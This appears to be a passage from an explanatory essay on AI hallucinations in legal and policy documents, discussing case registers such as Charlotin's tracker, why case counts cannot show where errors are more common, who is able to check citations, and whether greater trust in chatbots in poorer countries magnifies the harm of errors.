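The measurable harm is the delay. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the new draft will come at least 11 months after the first. The withdrawn draft had proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. The false references do not show that these proposals were wrong, and nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the policy's text.

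### Why cases can't show where errors are more common

Cases like these also occur outside the Global South. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York submitted at least six judgments that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case is listed in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public register of decisions around the world kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. According to its page, the register covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

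The register had 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Its page listed 1,455 in May 2026. By October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

The United States has 68% of the cases, probably because it has many lawsuits, has many lawyers who use AI, and publishes many of its rulings. Models are very unlikely to be worst on American law, so these counts are a poor measure of how often models make errors. To calculate an error rate, Charlotin would need to know how many filings in each country involved AI, including those in which every citation was correct.

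The register also misses errors that nobody has noticed. In May 2025 it covered 12 countries, including South Africa but not India, according to Willison (2025). The Mumbai tribunal had issued its order nine months earlier, but no court had yet found the false citations in it. South Africa's AI policy would not qualify, because the register covers only courts and tribunals.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a different counting rule, including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and reached 100 British cases in October 2026. Differences between that total and South Africa's or India's would mostly reflect how carefully people had looked for cases.

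Models may invent more citations for less documented legal systems. Smith and colleagues found that models recalled real academic references less well on obscure topics, and South African law probably makes up far less of the training text than American law. Researchers could test this by asking models for authorities on matched legal questions in several countries and counting the invented ones.

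### Who is able to check

Lawyers, librarians, judges and journalists caught all of these errors. They knew where to look and had a reason to do so. When a chatbot gives a farmer the wrong planting date, no opposing lawyer checks the answer, and if the crop fails, there may be nothing to link the loss to the chatbot. Court records therefore provide little evidence of the kinds of error most users would meet.

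Even lawyers can find citations hard to check. The New York lawyers in *Mata* said their limited research subscription had made it difficult to find the relevant cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, using tools over an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

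The researchers also found that restricted access to legal material limited even the best systems, which puts people without commercial subscriptions at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is likely to be greater where subscriptions cost more relative to income, although the study did not compare countries. Cost does not explain every failure, since the Pietermaritzburg firm could have searched SAFLII for free.

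### Whether trust makes the errors more dangerous

Some of the concern about users in poorer countries rests on the argument that chatbots are less accurate about those countries, that local sources for checking the answers are scarcer, and that people there trust AI more. If so, these users are more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to catch it.

Invented figures show how these effects could combine. Suppose that people in two countries each ask a chatbot 1,000 questions:

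| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong answers that users catch | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that users believe | 50 | 150 |

Users in Country B receive twice as many wrong answers and believe three times as many, so the gap in harm can be larger than the gap in accuracy.

The first part of the argument has the best evidence, from tests in which models answer the same question about different countries, although search can shrink the gap. The second part has some support, such as the scarcity of local citations in Ochiel's audit, but this scarcity doesn't show how often users who tried to check an answer would fail.

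Evidence about the public comes mainly from opinion surveys, which have generally found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in rich ones. These surveys often recruit people online, so they can miss much of the population in countries where many people are offline. If 40% of a country's adults use the internet and 70% of an online sample use chatbots, the share of all adults who use them could be as low as 28%. Online respondents also tend to be better educated and more urban than the rest of the population, so their attitudes may differ too.

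Survey results depend on the wording of the questions as much as on the sample. Someone who says they trust "AI" may be thinking of how it could help the economy, and could still doubt a chatbot's answer about the nearest clinic. People's reports of whether they check answers may also differ from what they do.

People who often catch a chatbot making mistakes about their own town may learn to doubt it, so trust could fall where accuracy is low, which would weaken the argument. The danger is greatest for facts that users cannot easily check from experience, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline. As in the Kenyan clinics, the harm also depends on what advice people would otherwise get.

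Researchers could directly measure how people respond to chatbot errors by giving people in several countries the same chatbot, planting a known number of errors in its answers about local matters, and recording who opens the sources, who spots the errors and who acts on them. Recruiting some participants in person would reach people whom online surveys miss.
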